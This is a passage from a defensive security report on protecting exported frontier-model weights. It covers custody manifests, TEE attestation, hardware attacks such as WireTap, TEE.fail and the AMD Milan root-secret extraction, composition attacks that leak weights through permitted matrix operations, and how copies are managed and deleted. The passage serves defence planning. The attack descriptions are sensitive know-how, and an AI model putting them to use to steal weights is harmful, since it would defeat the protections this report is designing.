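A developer faces much the same problem when it delivers a model to machines that a customer owns. *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (Lahiri, 2026) calls for new ways to verify such machines before releasing models to them. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in TEEs, proposed an open format for this purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer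 Infrastructure*.

A WCM file identifies a model's weights, lists the measurements of approved serving software and specifies what hardware evidence a server must supply. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service both sign it. The key service must also be configured in advance to accept a specific file, because an attacker could write a more lenient policy and sign it with their own keys.

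The exchange follows the same pattern as the protocol above, with a single-use challenge and a data key encrypted to a temporary public key. WCM also requires each server to renew its permission regularly, and a server whose permission lapses must stop serving and erase its key. This depends on a reliable clock, because if the customer can slow the server's clock, the permission may last much longer than the builder intended.

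Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of OPAQUE's software matched across 5,948 files.

The public demonstration is much more limited. It runs the key service and the server as one ordinary program, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the program released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The 91 public tests cover signatures, key release, custody while the model is running, and models derived from other models. They all passed, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. The tests support the logic of the format but provide little evidence of how well it works on real hardware.

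WCM also has not reached version 1.0. As OPAQUE describes it, the server communicates directly with the key service, so an isolated training cluster could not run that service itself. The cluster could instead treat the service as the destination TEE, wrap the data key to it once per export, and leave the daily releases and renewals to WCM.

Siddique acknowledges that an approved measurement doesn't show that the software is safe. A serving program that can export weights can still export them after it passes attestation. Siddique also notes that the reference software is written in Python, where marking a key as erased doesn't prove that it is gone from the server's memory. Pogorelec adds a more serious limit, which applies to every design that relies on attestation. An attacker who extracts an approved chip's signing key can produce signatures that are indistinguishable from the chip's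 own, and researchers have already demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware.

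## Where verified hardware falls short

Key release depends on a private key staying secret inside a chip. In 2025, university researchers extracted such keys from Intel server processors with cheap second-hand equipment. In 2026, another team extracted the secret behind an AMD processor's signing key using only software.

### Reading a server's memory from outside the processor

A TEE on a server's main processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, which plug into slots on the motherboard. The processor encrypts the data before sending it to them. The three best-known physical attacks of 2025 all used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot that gives the attacker access to the encrypted traffic.

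The encrypted traffic is useful to an attacker because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data written to the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognize repeated values and sometimes work out what they are. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step back from Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers. Intel accepted the weaker encryption to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The move to server processors also removed checks against altering memory or replaying its old contents.

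The first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older generation. WireTap extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Battering RAM, developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that actively manipulates signals to reach memory that should be off limits. TEE.fail, from the same team as WireTap, later extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the current generation.

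| Attack | Processors | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel, with DDR4 | Second-hand electronics | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 | A module costing under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a program in an AMD TEE |

TEE.fail matters most for a new data center. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues took the key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so a policy that demands the latest firmware would have accepted that machine. Their equipment also cost less than the roughly $170,000 that an earlier study had estimated for comparable equipment.

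An SL5 attacker could afford either price, so access is the more important obstacle. The attacker needs physical access to the motherboard and control of the server's operating system. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* quotes a news report that describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. KU Leuven says that data center maintenance staff could get the access Battering RAM needs, and that the attack leaves no trace. Gaining control of the operating system is hard in practice, but TEEs are supposed to protect data even from an attacker who controls it.

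Intel promised no fix and repeated that it considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Intel also indicated to the researchers that no software update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that TEE designers in general have given up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for very low overhead, and that cloud customers have to trust the provider to guard the hardware.

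### What an attacker can do with a stolen attestation key

An attacker with a stolen key can forge an attestation for a machine that has no protection. If the forged attestation lists the approved measurements and the attacker's temporary public key, a key service that relies on it will send the attacker the data key. The attacker can then decrypt a stolen copy of the package anywhere.

Chuang and colleagues forged a processor's attestation and presented a genuine NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications then passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running with no TEE protection. With the processor's attestation forged, nothing reliable tied the GPU to the machine making the request.

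The list of approved chips in the key-release policy now matters much more, because with it a forger needs the key of a listed chip and can't just buy any affected server. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and several blockchain projects that rely on TEEs are adopting them or checking that a server is in a known cloud data center.

An attacker needs only one listed chip, though. If the attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of spending a few undisturbed minutes with any particular server, the chance of reaching at least one of 1,000 listed servers is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 percent. A shorter list reduces that chance. It also helps if the key service answers only over cables inside the building, because the attacker then also needs a machine on that internal network.

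The exchange by courier between two TEEs resists forged attestations better than a key service on the internet does. A forger can get a false attestation in through the diode, and the training cluster may wrap the data key for the forger. But the couriers take the wrapped key to the real data center, so the forger still has to copy both the key and the package on the way. If the developer has combined the wrapping with a symmetric key installed at the destination, the forger needs that key as well. The real destination can't unwrap the data key, so the developer at least learns that something is wrong.

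An attacker may be able to steal a key from genuine hardware without forging anything. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes all hold the same master key inside TEEs. They read one node's private key from its protected memory and used it to obtain the master key. An exported model has the same weakness if a thousand servers hold the same data key. A thief could take it from one genuine, correctly attested server, and the key service's log would show nothing unusual.

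### Stealing the secret without touching the server

Guards can't stop an attack over the network, even if they keep out people with interposers. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root attestation secret of AMD's EPYC Milan using only software. Milan was the first generation with SEV-SNP, AMD's current type of TEE.

AMD had designed SEV-SNP to survive the theft of a signing key. Each chip holds a root secret and hashes it repeatedly to make its signing key. The older the firmware, the more times the chip applies the hash:

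root secret → key for version 3 → key for version 2 → key for version 1

Each firmware version's key is derived through a chain of hashes that runs from newer versions to older ones. Because a hash can't be reversed, an attacker who breaks into version 1 can't work out the key for version 2. After such a theft, a developer can make the stolen key useless by installing newer firmware and accepting only attestations from that version.

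The attack by Shen and Qin defeats this defense because it yields the root secret, from which an attacker can calculate the key for every version, including future ones. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware with an older version, which administrators can do remotely on many servers. Part of the flaw lies in startup code that AMD cannot change in finished chips. Shen and Qin reported their findings to AMD in January and April 2026.

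The attack was demonstrated only on AMD's Milan processors, so a developer can avoid it by leaving that generation off its list. But one of the two flaws had appeared in an AMD security bulletin in 2021, without technical details, and nobody published a working attack for more than four years, which is a bad sign for other processors. A state agency could have found one earlier and kept it secret.

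The policy table for key release also understates the importance of a chip's history. An attacker could extract a chip's root secret while the chip sits in a warehouse or while someone else rents the server. The developer may later inspect that chip, find nothing wrong and add it to the list of approved chips. New chips from a controlled supply chain are therefore safer than used ones.

### Keeping the host out of the accelerator's business

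Most of the problems so far start in the main processor, which does little of the model's arithmetic but which current accelerators rely on for security. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory isolation and code verification of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the processor's TEE. If that TEE fails, the GPU's protection fails too, even if the GPU has no known flaws.

The alternative, described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, is a design in which only the accelerator can use the data key. The processor passes along encrypted data that it can't decrypt, so its software doesn't have to run in a TEE, and an interposer on the server's memory would capture only that encrypted data. The accelerator's own memory usually sits in the same package as its computing chip, with no slot where someone could insert an interposer.

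Ascend-CC, a 2024 design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, takes this approach. Thiergart and colleagues cite it as one of two promising ways forward because the accelerator itself controls which memory the host can reach and its firmware checks the sequence of tasks. However, Ascend-CC is a research architecture, and developers can't add its features to GPUs they already own.

The SL5 draft turns the idea into requirements for every accelerator in a Weight Enclave:

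| Requirement | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|
| An identity key from the factory and key storage that the host cannot read | Impersonating the accelerator or stealing its keys |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | Reading the weights from a compromised host |
| Encrypted links between accelerators, which identify each other without the host | Tapping the cables or inserting a false accelerator |
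| Only firmware signed by the manufacturer | Replacing the software that enforces the other protections |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | Probing the places where weights are unencrypted |

The order of operations matters too. The accelerator must cut off the host's access to the part of memory holding incoming data before decrypting it, and must finish encrypting whatever the host will receive before restoring access. If either step happens late, the host could briefly read the weights.

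Tamper protection can include erasing the data when a sensor detects an intrusion. A data center can set these sensors to high sensitivity, because it can reload an exported model from its encrypted storage after a false alarm. The protection has to cover the whole chip, because a thief who can probe the computing cores can read the weights without attacking the key storage.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing can bypass every other mechanism, and they want chipmakers to use anti-tamper measures from the design stage onward. They also note that hardware security features take years to develop, and they leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. This is a real doubt for an SL5 target of 2028 or 2029.

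### Combining permitted operations to leak the weights

An accelerator that runs only approved code can still leak the weights. It runs a long series of small programs, called kernels, and on many systems the host controls which kernel runs next and on what data. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which a compromised host arranges individually permitted operations in a harmful order. They say current implementations have no mechanism to prevent this.

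The host could steal weights using only operations that the accelerator has to permit. Serving a model consists largely of multiplying weight matrices by lists of numbers, so the accelerator has to permit multiplication. It also has to permit sending results out so that users get answers. Suppose a weight matrix has rows (2, 5) and (7, 3). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (2, 7), the matrix's first column. If the host can choose the input and send the result straight out, it has copied two weights. Copying a matrix with 3,072 columns this way would take 3,072 multiplications. Attestation would not reveal the theft, because every program involved has the approved measurement.

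One remedy is to have the accelerator's firmware check the whole sequence. The firmware accepts a multiplication only where the approved model calls for one and only with the expected input, and it releases only the final output. This requires the cooperation of the chipmaker, which writes the firmware.

The other remedy is to fuse many small kernels into a few large ones, so that the host never has access to intermediate results. Someone then has to verify that no fused kernel leaks data, alone or in combination with the others. A developer can apply this remedy without the chipmaker, but Thiergart and colleagues expect it to make the software more complex. They leave open whether either remedy is practical for training, serving, fine-tuning and the study of a model's inner workings. Serving looks like the easiest case because it repeats nearly the same steps for every token, whereas researchers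 who study a model want to see the intermediate values that fusing would hide.

A deployment data center only needs to serve the model, so its accelerators can reject every sequence except the one for serving, while a training cluster has to permit many more. Exported weights can benefit from this difference.

### What accelerators support in 2026

The SL5 requirements go well beyond what companies sell. The blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by elsiejang1, based on public documentation as of about early 2026, found on-chip confidential computing only in NVIDIA's products.

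| Accelerator | Protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100) | TEE on the chip | Restricts access to the GPU's memory but does not encrypt it; no support for large-scale training |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200) | TEE on the chip, with encrypted links between GPUs | Depends on the processor's TEE |
| AMD Instinct | Encrypted connection to the processor's TEE | No TEE on the accelerator |
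| Google TPUv7 | Secure startup and a built-in root of trust | No on-chip memory encryption |
| AWS Trainium | Isolation and attestation by Amazon's server platform | No on-chip memory encryption |

A Google representative confirmed to the post's author in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator, and said the company might plan to add it if demand grew. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its Rubin generation would extend this protection to the CPUs, GPUs and links of an entire rack. That would cover larger models, but because the protected boundary includes the CPUs, its security probably still depends on them.

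The gaps matter because developers use several kinds of hardware. Anthropic, for example, trains and serves its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. If a developer exports one model to all three, a thief can target whichever has the weakest protection. Keeping the most capable model on NVIDIA hardware would avoid this, but that model then couldn't use much of the developer's capacity.

### The performance cost

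Performance overhead used to be a good reason to avoid accelerator TEEs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this overhead on a server with eight B200 GPUs by running each workload with the protection on and off, using the same machine and disks.

| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU with patched software | Under 1% |
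| Serving on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Serving on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Serving on one GPU with unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large losses came mostly from software. In one test, each command from the processor to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds with the protection on and 3.45 without it, a difference of about 12. One serving program issued about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added

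185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this cost. In a simplified test that bundled a whole step into one command, the slowdown fell from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. Fewer separate commands would also give a compromised host fewer pieces to rearrange, so the fused kernels that Thiergart and colleagues propose might improve speed as well as security.

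The remaining performance loss comes mainly from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which reduces the bandwidth of those links by roughly 10 to 18 percent. The effect on users depends on the length of the answer. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the loss was about 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens and about 1 percent for answers of 2,048.

A developer that would need 1,000 servers without protection would need about 31 more if protection reduced throughput by 3 percent, and 538 more if it reduced throughput by 35 percent. Protection also makes the weights load more slowly, but this only affects startup. The 4-bit version of the 2-trillion-parameter model fits on eight B200s, with 125 GB on each. If all eight GPUs load at once, each at the 3.5 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured, loading would take about 36 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds without protection.

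The study has limits for an exporter. The 8-bit version needs a second server, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, though NVIDIA reports similar results. Their server used Xeon 6 processors, which Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. The 3 percent figure covers protection against intruders in the server's software, but not the resistance to physical attack that RAND asks for from SL4 upward.

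### How much a guarded building helps

Intel and AMD could reply that nobody should expect a TEE to replace physical security. Guards and cameras protect the servers in a well-run data center, and an intruder would have to open a server, insert a circuit board and leave unnoticed. This is a strong reply to the interposer attacks, which all require physical access to the motherboard. It also applies to exporting weights, because the developer has already accredited the destination and could require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server.

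In such a building, key release is a useful second layer. It stops a remote intruder who takes over a server's operating system from reading the weights, and also a dishonest administrator without physical access to the server. To use an interposer, an attacker needs both control of the software and someone inside the building. The guards don't prevent attacks like the one on Milan, so the developer still has to choose its processors carefully and drop a generation from the list when researchers break it.

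Physical security is a much weaker defense when the developer doesn't trust the people who run the data center. Cloud providers and chipmakers promote confidential computing partly as a way to run a model on someone else's machines without trusting the owner. But the owner employs the guards, controls the cameras and can take a server out for repair. If a government orders the owner to cooperate, attackers can work in the data hall for as long as they like, using equipment that costs less than $1,000.

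Contracts and inspections can make tampering riskier for the data center's owner, but they don't make the hardware more resistant to it. Until accelerators can protect the weights from their host computers and from physical probing, a developer that sends its strongest model to a data center it doesn't trust should assume that a determined state can obtain the data key there.

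## Copies of the weights at deployment data centers

An export delivers one encrypted package, but a data center needs many copies of the weights to serve many users. Each copy is complete, so a thief needs to steal only one. The developer has to protect every copy for as long as it exists, including any it has forgotten.

### From one package to a thousand copies

Once the package has passed its checks, the destination TEE re-encrypts the weights with a local key and writes them to central storage. The 4-bit version of the 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB and fits on one server with eight accelerators. If a data center has 1,000 such servers and the storage sends the weights to one server after another at 100 Gbit/s, each transfer takes 80 seconds and all 1,000 take about 22 hours.

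Distribution is much faster if each server passes the weights on to others. The number of machines with a copy then doubles every 80 seconds, and every server has one after ten rounds, or a little over 13 minutes. But every server then needs permission to send a terabyte to its neighbors, so an intruder's transfer of the same size looks like normal traffic. If only central storage may send weights, a large transfer from any other machine stands out. Sending every copy from central storage takes longer, but the wait seems worthwhile for perhaps a dozen exports a year.

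When a server starts, it gets the data key and decrypts the weights into its accelerators' memory. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it can't avoid this step because homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on numbers without decrypting them, is not yet practical at the scale of AI inference. A server that restarts once a month therefore keeps decrypted weights in memory for a month at a time.

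| Place | Form of the copy | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage | Encrypted | Until someone deletes it or destroys the key |
| Servers' local disks | Encrypted | Possibly beyond deletion, in a drive's hidden spare memory |
| Accelerator memory | Usable by the chip | Until the server stops and clears the memory |
| Backups | Encrypted, if staff made them from central storage | Until someone remembers to delete them |
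| Crash records | Possibly unencrypted | Until someone finds them |

A crash record is a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves after a failure to help engineers find the cause. A TEE should keep protected memory out of these records, but not every site uses a TEE.

Accelerator memory can also keep data longer than intended. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, warns that if nobody clears this memory after a job, the next customer on the same chip may be able to read what is left. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let a malicious program extract data from a GPU's memory, possibly including weights. A developer can avoid sharing chips with other customers by renting whole servers, but their memory still needs to be cleared before anyone else uses them.

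Guo and Tomlinson also report that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily, sometimes hourly. Technicians are constantly removing parts, including drives that hold weights. The site should destroy failed drives on the premises, even if that means giving up the manufacturer's warranty.

### Copies that nobody manages

RAND's attack category of additional, less secure copies covers copies that somebody made on purpose, such as a backup or a research team's local copy, but that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't protected properly. It also covers copies that survive by accident, such as an old checkpoint or a file that a researcher meant to keep for a day.

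RAND's examples come from ordinary organizations. Attackers got into Uber's user data through database backups in a less secure environment outside its live service. A laptop stolen from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel.

In a 2023 case closer in scale to a model's weights, Microsoft accidentally made 38 TB of confidential data public because an access token, a digital pass to its cloud storage, covered more data than intended. RAND classifies the case as a configuration error, but much of the harm came from extra copies. The exposed data included backups of employees' computers, which contained passwords, keys and over 30,000 internal messages.

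The same amount of storage could hold the 4-bit model 38 times. The size of the weights makes them hard to smuggle out through a low-bandwidth channel, but it doesn't protect them if somebody puts them in storage that can be reached from the internet. Encryption would help only if the key were stored elsewhere, and the Microsoft backups contained keys too.

RAND counts two leaks of leading models, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. These also involved copies outside the developer's control. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved outside researchers when someone posted them online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked the company's model.

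RAND's SL2 benchmark allows for untracked copies, but requires an organization either to prevent copies that break its rules or to search for them regularly. A search can find a file with a known name or hash, but it can easily miss weights that someone has encrypted, split into pieces or quantized again.

### Why one export creates lasting exposure

If a developer sends the model to five sites by courier and each trip takes ten hours, the copies spend a total of 50 hours in transit. The sites then store the weights until the next version arrives. If that takes four months, the copies spend a total of 14,400 hours in storage, almost 300 times as long as in transit. A developer that concentrates on the journey and neglects storage would therefore leave the weights poorly protected for most of their time outside the cluster.

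Every site that can decrypt the model has all of it, so adding sites doesn't divide the risk. Replacing the model doesn't remove the exposure either, because a site needs both the old and new versions during an update and will probably keep the old one for a while in case the new one has a fault. The old weights may still be dangerous after the developer retires them, particularly if few other models can do the same things.

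An intruder may also survive the replacement. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code in a server's firmware can persist after staff reinstall the operating system and replace the disks. The code could hide in the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely. An intruder there could wait through several versions of the weights and steal the best one.

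Control of a site may also change. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, according to RAND, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Accreditation a month earlier would not have prevented this. In August 2026, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* set out a nine-month research program on the security risks of sites abroad. A developer that exports weights has to consider who may control a site for as long as any usable copy could remain there, which could be well after the model goes out of service.

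### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centers would limit this exposure by protecting the weights at their destination with partitions, diodes and formally verified protocols. RAND intends these facilities to meet SL5 and to run only already trained models.

To verify a protocol formally, specialists write an exact mathematical description of what it may do and prove that the design meets that description for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. A proof doesn't show that the description covers every danger or that the factory built the hardware as designed. RAND keeps the facility's features to a minimum, which also leaves less to verify, and applies its method from the overall concept down to the circuits.

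In March 2026, a RAND researcher and a co-author described similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026). They listed the steps that an AI data center performs, removed every step and feature they considered unnecessary, and then set constraints on what remained.

| Topic | Comer and Young's choice | Likely effect on exported weights |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, with delays | Users may have to wait for answers |
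| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Attackers can't enter remotely, but staff can't make remote repairs |
| Design | Custom-built for one purpose | Fewer features that could contain a flaw |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Fewer drives and parts that could carry malware |
| People | Minimal staff on site | Fewer insiders to recruit |

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside". If they are right, a developer can't expect TEEs and careful key release to make an ordinary cloud site safe.

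An inward diode suits a serving site better than a training cluster. The training cluster has to export weights, so it needs an outbound route for very large files. Weights never need to leave a serving site, which can receive each new model through the diode and destroy old drives inside the building.

The site also needs an outbound channel to send answers to users. This channel never has to carry anything as large as a model, and nobody has a legitimate reason to raise its bandwidth cap. With a cap of 1 Mbit/s, a thief would need 93 days to send out the 4-bit weights. The cap also limits how many users the site can serve.

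RAND claims that organizations can build these sites now, but it also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so this is best read as a claim about the components, not about a facility that has already withstood attack. A flaw in fixed software may also remain until someone can replace it in person.

RAND acknowledges that the design's restrictions limit its general use, and recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company with millions of customers who expect immediate answers and frequent updates would need a different design for most of its capacity.

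### Weights in partner clouds

Amazon Bedrock, a commercial cloud service, lets customers use models from many developers. According to Amazon's description, quoted on the support forum page *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, each developer uploads its models to an escrow account, and Amazon's inference account has permission to use them. The developer can't see customers' prompts or the service's logs.

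This arrangement protects customers' data from the developer, but it does much less to protect the weights from Amazon. Poolside, which develops AI models for programming, says that its models on Bedrock are encrypted in storage. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but not if an intruder controls the account that is allowed to run the model, because that account needs to use the decrypted weights.

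Cloud services also spread models across regions. According to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026), a customized model is available by default only in the region where the customer created it, and the customer must copy it to another region to use it there. For Amazon's standard models, a customer can send a request to a group of regions. *Implementing cross-region inference with Amazon Bedrock while maintaining your landing zone structure* gives the example of a customer in Frankfurt who uses a group covering the European Union. Each region that can serve a model must have a copy of its weights.

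Poolside's newer documentation describes Bedrock as the older deployment route. New deployments can run models on local GPUs or connect to outside services. With local GPUs, the weights move to machines that the customer manages. This may suit the customer's privacy needs, but each such customer adds another place where the developer has to worry about the weights.

Some vendors are trying to protect weights in these settings. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes unlocking a proprietary model on outside infrastructure only after verifying the hardware's identity. This protection depends on the security of that hardware, and physical attacks have already exposed weaknesses in it.

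### Weights in classified and air-gapped systems

Governments often want models on networks that have no connection to the developer. German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude reached the US Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Those two companies ran the software platforms and cloud services that hosted the model. OpenAI's o3 runs on Los Alamos National Laboratory's own Venado supercomputer.

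Customers who use air-gapped systems are usually most concerned about their own data. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) presents these systems as a response to worries about data sovereignty, security and privacy in cloud-based models. The isolation also helps protect the weights, since a remote thief has no direct connection to the machines that hold them.

However, the developer loses nearly all ability to monitor its model. Precision Federal, a contractor that installs such systems, says they get no automatic updates and send out no reports on how they are running. Customers choose a model and its software, use them for months, and then replace them through a formal transfer between security domains. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw in the meantime, it can't fix the model or switch it off remotely.

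Weights may also pass through less protected places on the way in. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that data staging areas and cloud tools around the laboratories' classified systems often operate in less restricted spaces. It predicts that attackers will turn to these areas and tools, and to outside partners, as the laboratories become harder to penetrate. A package should therefore stay encrypted until it is inside the classified system, and the staging area should never receive the key.

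German reports that the Pentagon barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic after the company asked for limits on how the government could use its models. A developer in this position may want its weights removed from a network that its staff have no clearance to inspect. Before delivering the weights, it should agree with the customer on how the customer will delete them, while both sides still want the deal.

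### What NIST and RAND ask for

No established standard covers all this, as Guo and Tomlinson note. Their draft, SP 800-239, is meant as a foundation for later guidelines. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and the supply chain to separate work. NIST took public comments on the draft until September 25, 2026.

The draft describes a three-way trust problem. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the data center's operator has to guard against malicious code from both. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing and continuous checks on every user and device. They also recommend recording who accessed each model and which version they used, and having a person approve each model before it goes into service. For some high-security sites, they suggest limiting how fast data can enter or leave.

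These measures would make theft harder to commit and easier to investigate. But the draft does not require an inventory of every copy, a separate key for each site, or proof of deletion, so a site could follow the draft's advice and still lose track of old weights.

The main controls for deployed weights in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* are encryption, restricted access and keeping the weights on secure servers instead of local devices. An appendix lists all 19 controls, which also include isolated storage, checks with hashes and digital signatures, and a central inventory of models in production.

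RAND also recommends regular backups, partly to prevent theft. This seems mistaken for exported weights, because a backup can restore a damaged model but is also another copy to steal. The developer still has the frozen checkpoint in its training cluster and can send a new package within a day or two, so a deployment site needs at most a second encrypted copy in the same building.

### Counting copies and separating keys

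A useful inventory would record every approved copy, with its site, storage device, model version, key and planned deletion date. Operators can use it to detect that an approved copy is missing, but not to rule out other copies, because stolen copies wouldn't be listed.

The site can compare the inventory with its network logs. If 1,000 servers each restart once a month and fetch 1 TB of weights from central storage each time, about 33 TB cross the network every day. An extra copy adds only 3 percent to that day's traffic, and staff will notice it only if they match each transfer to a restart. If servers keep encrypted copies on their own disks, restarts don't cause this traffic, so even a single unexpected transfer is easy to notice. More copies can therefore make theft easier to detect, although they also mean more disks to destroy later.

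Encrypting each site's copy of the weights with a different key limits what a thief can do with a stolen copy or key. If five sites share one key, a thief can decrypt the ciphertext from any site with the key from any other, so all 25 combinations work. With separate keys, the thief needs the ciphertext and key from the same site, which leaves only five. A leaked key also reveals which site it came from.

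DVD encryption shows the danger of widely shared secrets. RAND notes that the accidental exposure of a decryption key made the system permanently useless. Manufacturers could not change the encryption on discs people already owned, just as a developer can't change the encryption on a package a thief has already copied.

Using a separate encryption key for each site doesn't help once someone has decrypted the weights, because every site has the same weights. To trace a stolen model, the developer could make tiny changes to the weights at each site. Each version would then need its own approved hash and safety tests, and a thief might remove the changes by rounding the weights again.

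### Expiry and proof of deletion

An expiry date sets when the site must stop using a model and erase its key. If a new version arrives every four months, a developer might set expiry at five months to allow for a late delivery. Expiry prevents a properly working site from keeping an old model indefinitely through neglect. It has no effect on a thief who already has the key and the ciphertext, or on a site whose operator has disabled the check.

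Expiry may also deter customers such as hospital networks and military commands, because the model could shut down during an emergency if a courier is late. The developer can allow a longer period, but the weights then stay usable for longer if its relationship with the customer breaks down.

The fastest way to delete encrypted weights is to destroy their key. Overwriting 1 TB on each of 1,000 servers would take over half an hour per disk at 500 MB per second, and could miss the drives' spare memory. Destroying every copy of one 32-byte key makes all the ciphertext unreadable at once, but a single forgotten backup of the key would leave it all recoverable. A TEE can sign a statement that its program has erased the key, which is good evidence if the hardware is sound and the key has never left the TEE.

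A developer can test whether an 8 TB drive still has room for the weights by filling it with 8 TB of new random data and then reading all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a drive that returns every bit has no room left in its normal storage for the old weights. But if the drive has another 5 percent of hidden memory, it could keep 400 GB of them, and three such drives could hide the full 1 TB. Someone could also have moved the weights to another machine before the test.

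Destroying drives in front of witnesses removes doubt about hidden memory in those drives, but not about copies on other drives. Every method has this limit, because a developer can check that a known copy is gone but can't prove that nobody made another. When an outside company or government runs the site, the developer has to rely partly on the operator's word. A developer should not send the weights to an operator unless it could accept that operator keeping a permanent copy.

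## Serving from the training site

A developer that can't accept anyone else having a permanent copy of the weights can keep them at the training site and run the model there. Customers send their questions to the site, and only the answers leave. This avoids sending the weights by courier or giving an outside data center the key, but the site has to accept messages from unknown people at any time of day.

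### Serving the developer's own staff

Thiergart and colleagues already have the model answer from inside its Weight Enclave, but only for the developer's own researchers and AI models.

That limit suits the kind of company they have in mind, which is close to automating AI research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be one or two years from building its successor on its own. If internal research then earns such a company more than sales, it gives up little by keeping its best model to itself.

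The argument suits a company with enough capital to do without selling access, but one that pays for its chips with those sales can't wait for automated research to become profitable. If it opens the site to customers, it can still follow the draft's rules on walls, staff and hardware, but it breaks the ban on outside connections and can no longer claim to meet the standard.

### Why inference already runs beside training

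Much of the equipment for serving is already at the training site because reinforcement learning needs it. In this stage of training, the model writes answers to many problems, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The process then repeats with the new weights. Writing the answers is ordinary inference, and developers often run it on separate machines with the same software they use to serve customers.

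These machines can take up a large part of a cluster. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi-K2, a 1-trillion-parameter model, on 64 servers, using 32 to train the model and 32 to generate answers. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 256 GPUs for training and 128 for generation.

The machines that generate outputs need fresh weights after each training step. An older method collects the weights on one or a few machines, which send them to all the others, so the network cards on those few machines limit the transfer speed. In the newer method, each training GPU writes its own slice of the model directly into the memory of the GPUs that need it. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares the two methods on Kimi-K2. *LlamaRL* (2025) and *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describe other fast systems.

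| Source | Weights | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| *LlamaRL* | Several terabytes, across thousands of GPUs | About 2 seconds |
| *Every Step Evolves* | System built for models such as the trillion-parameter Ring-1T | Under 1 second |
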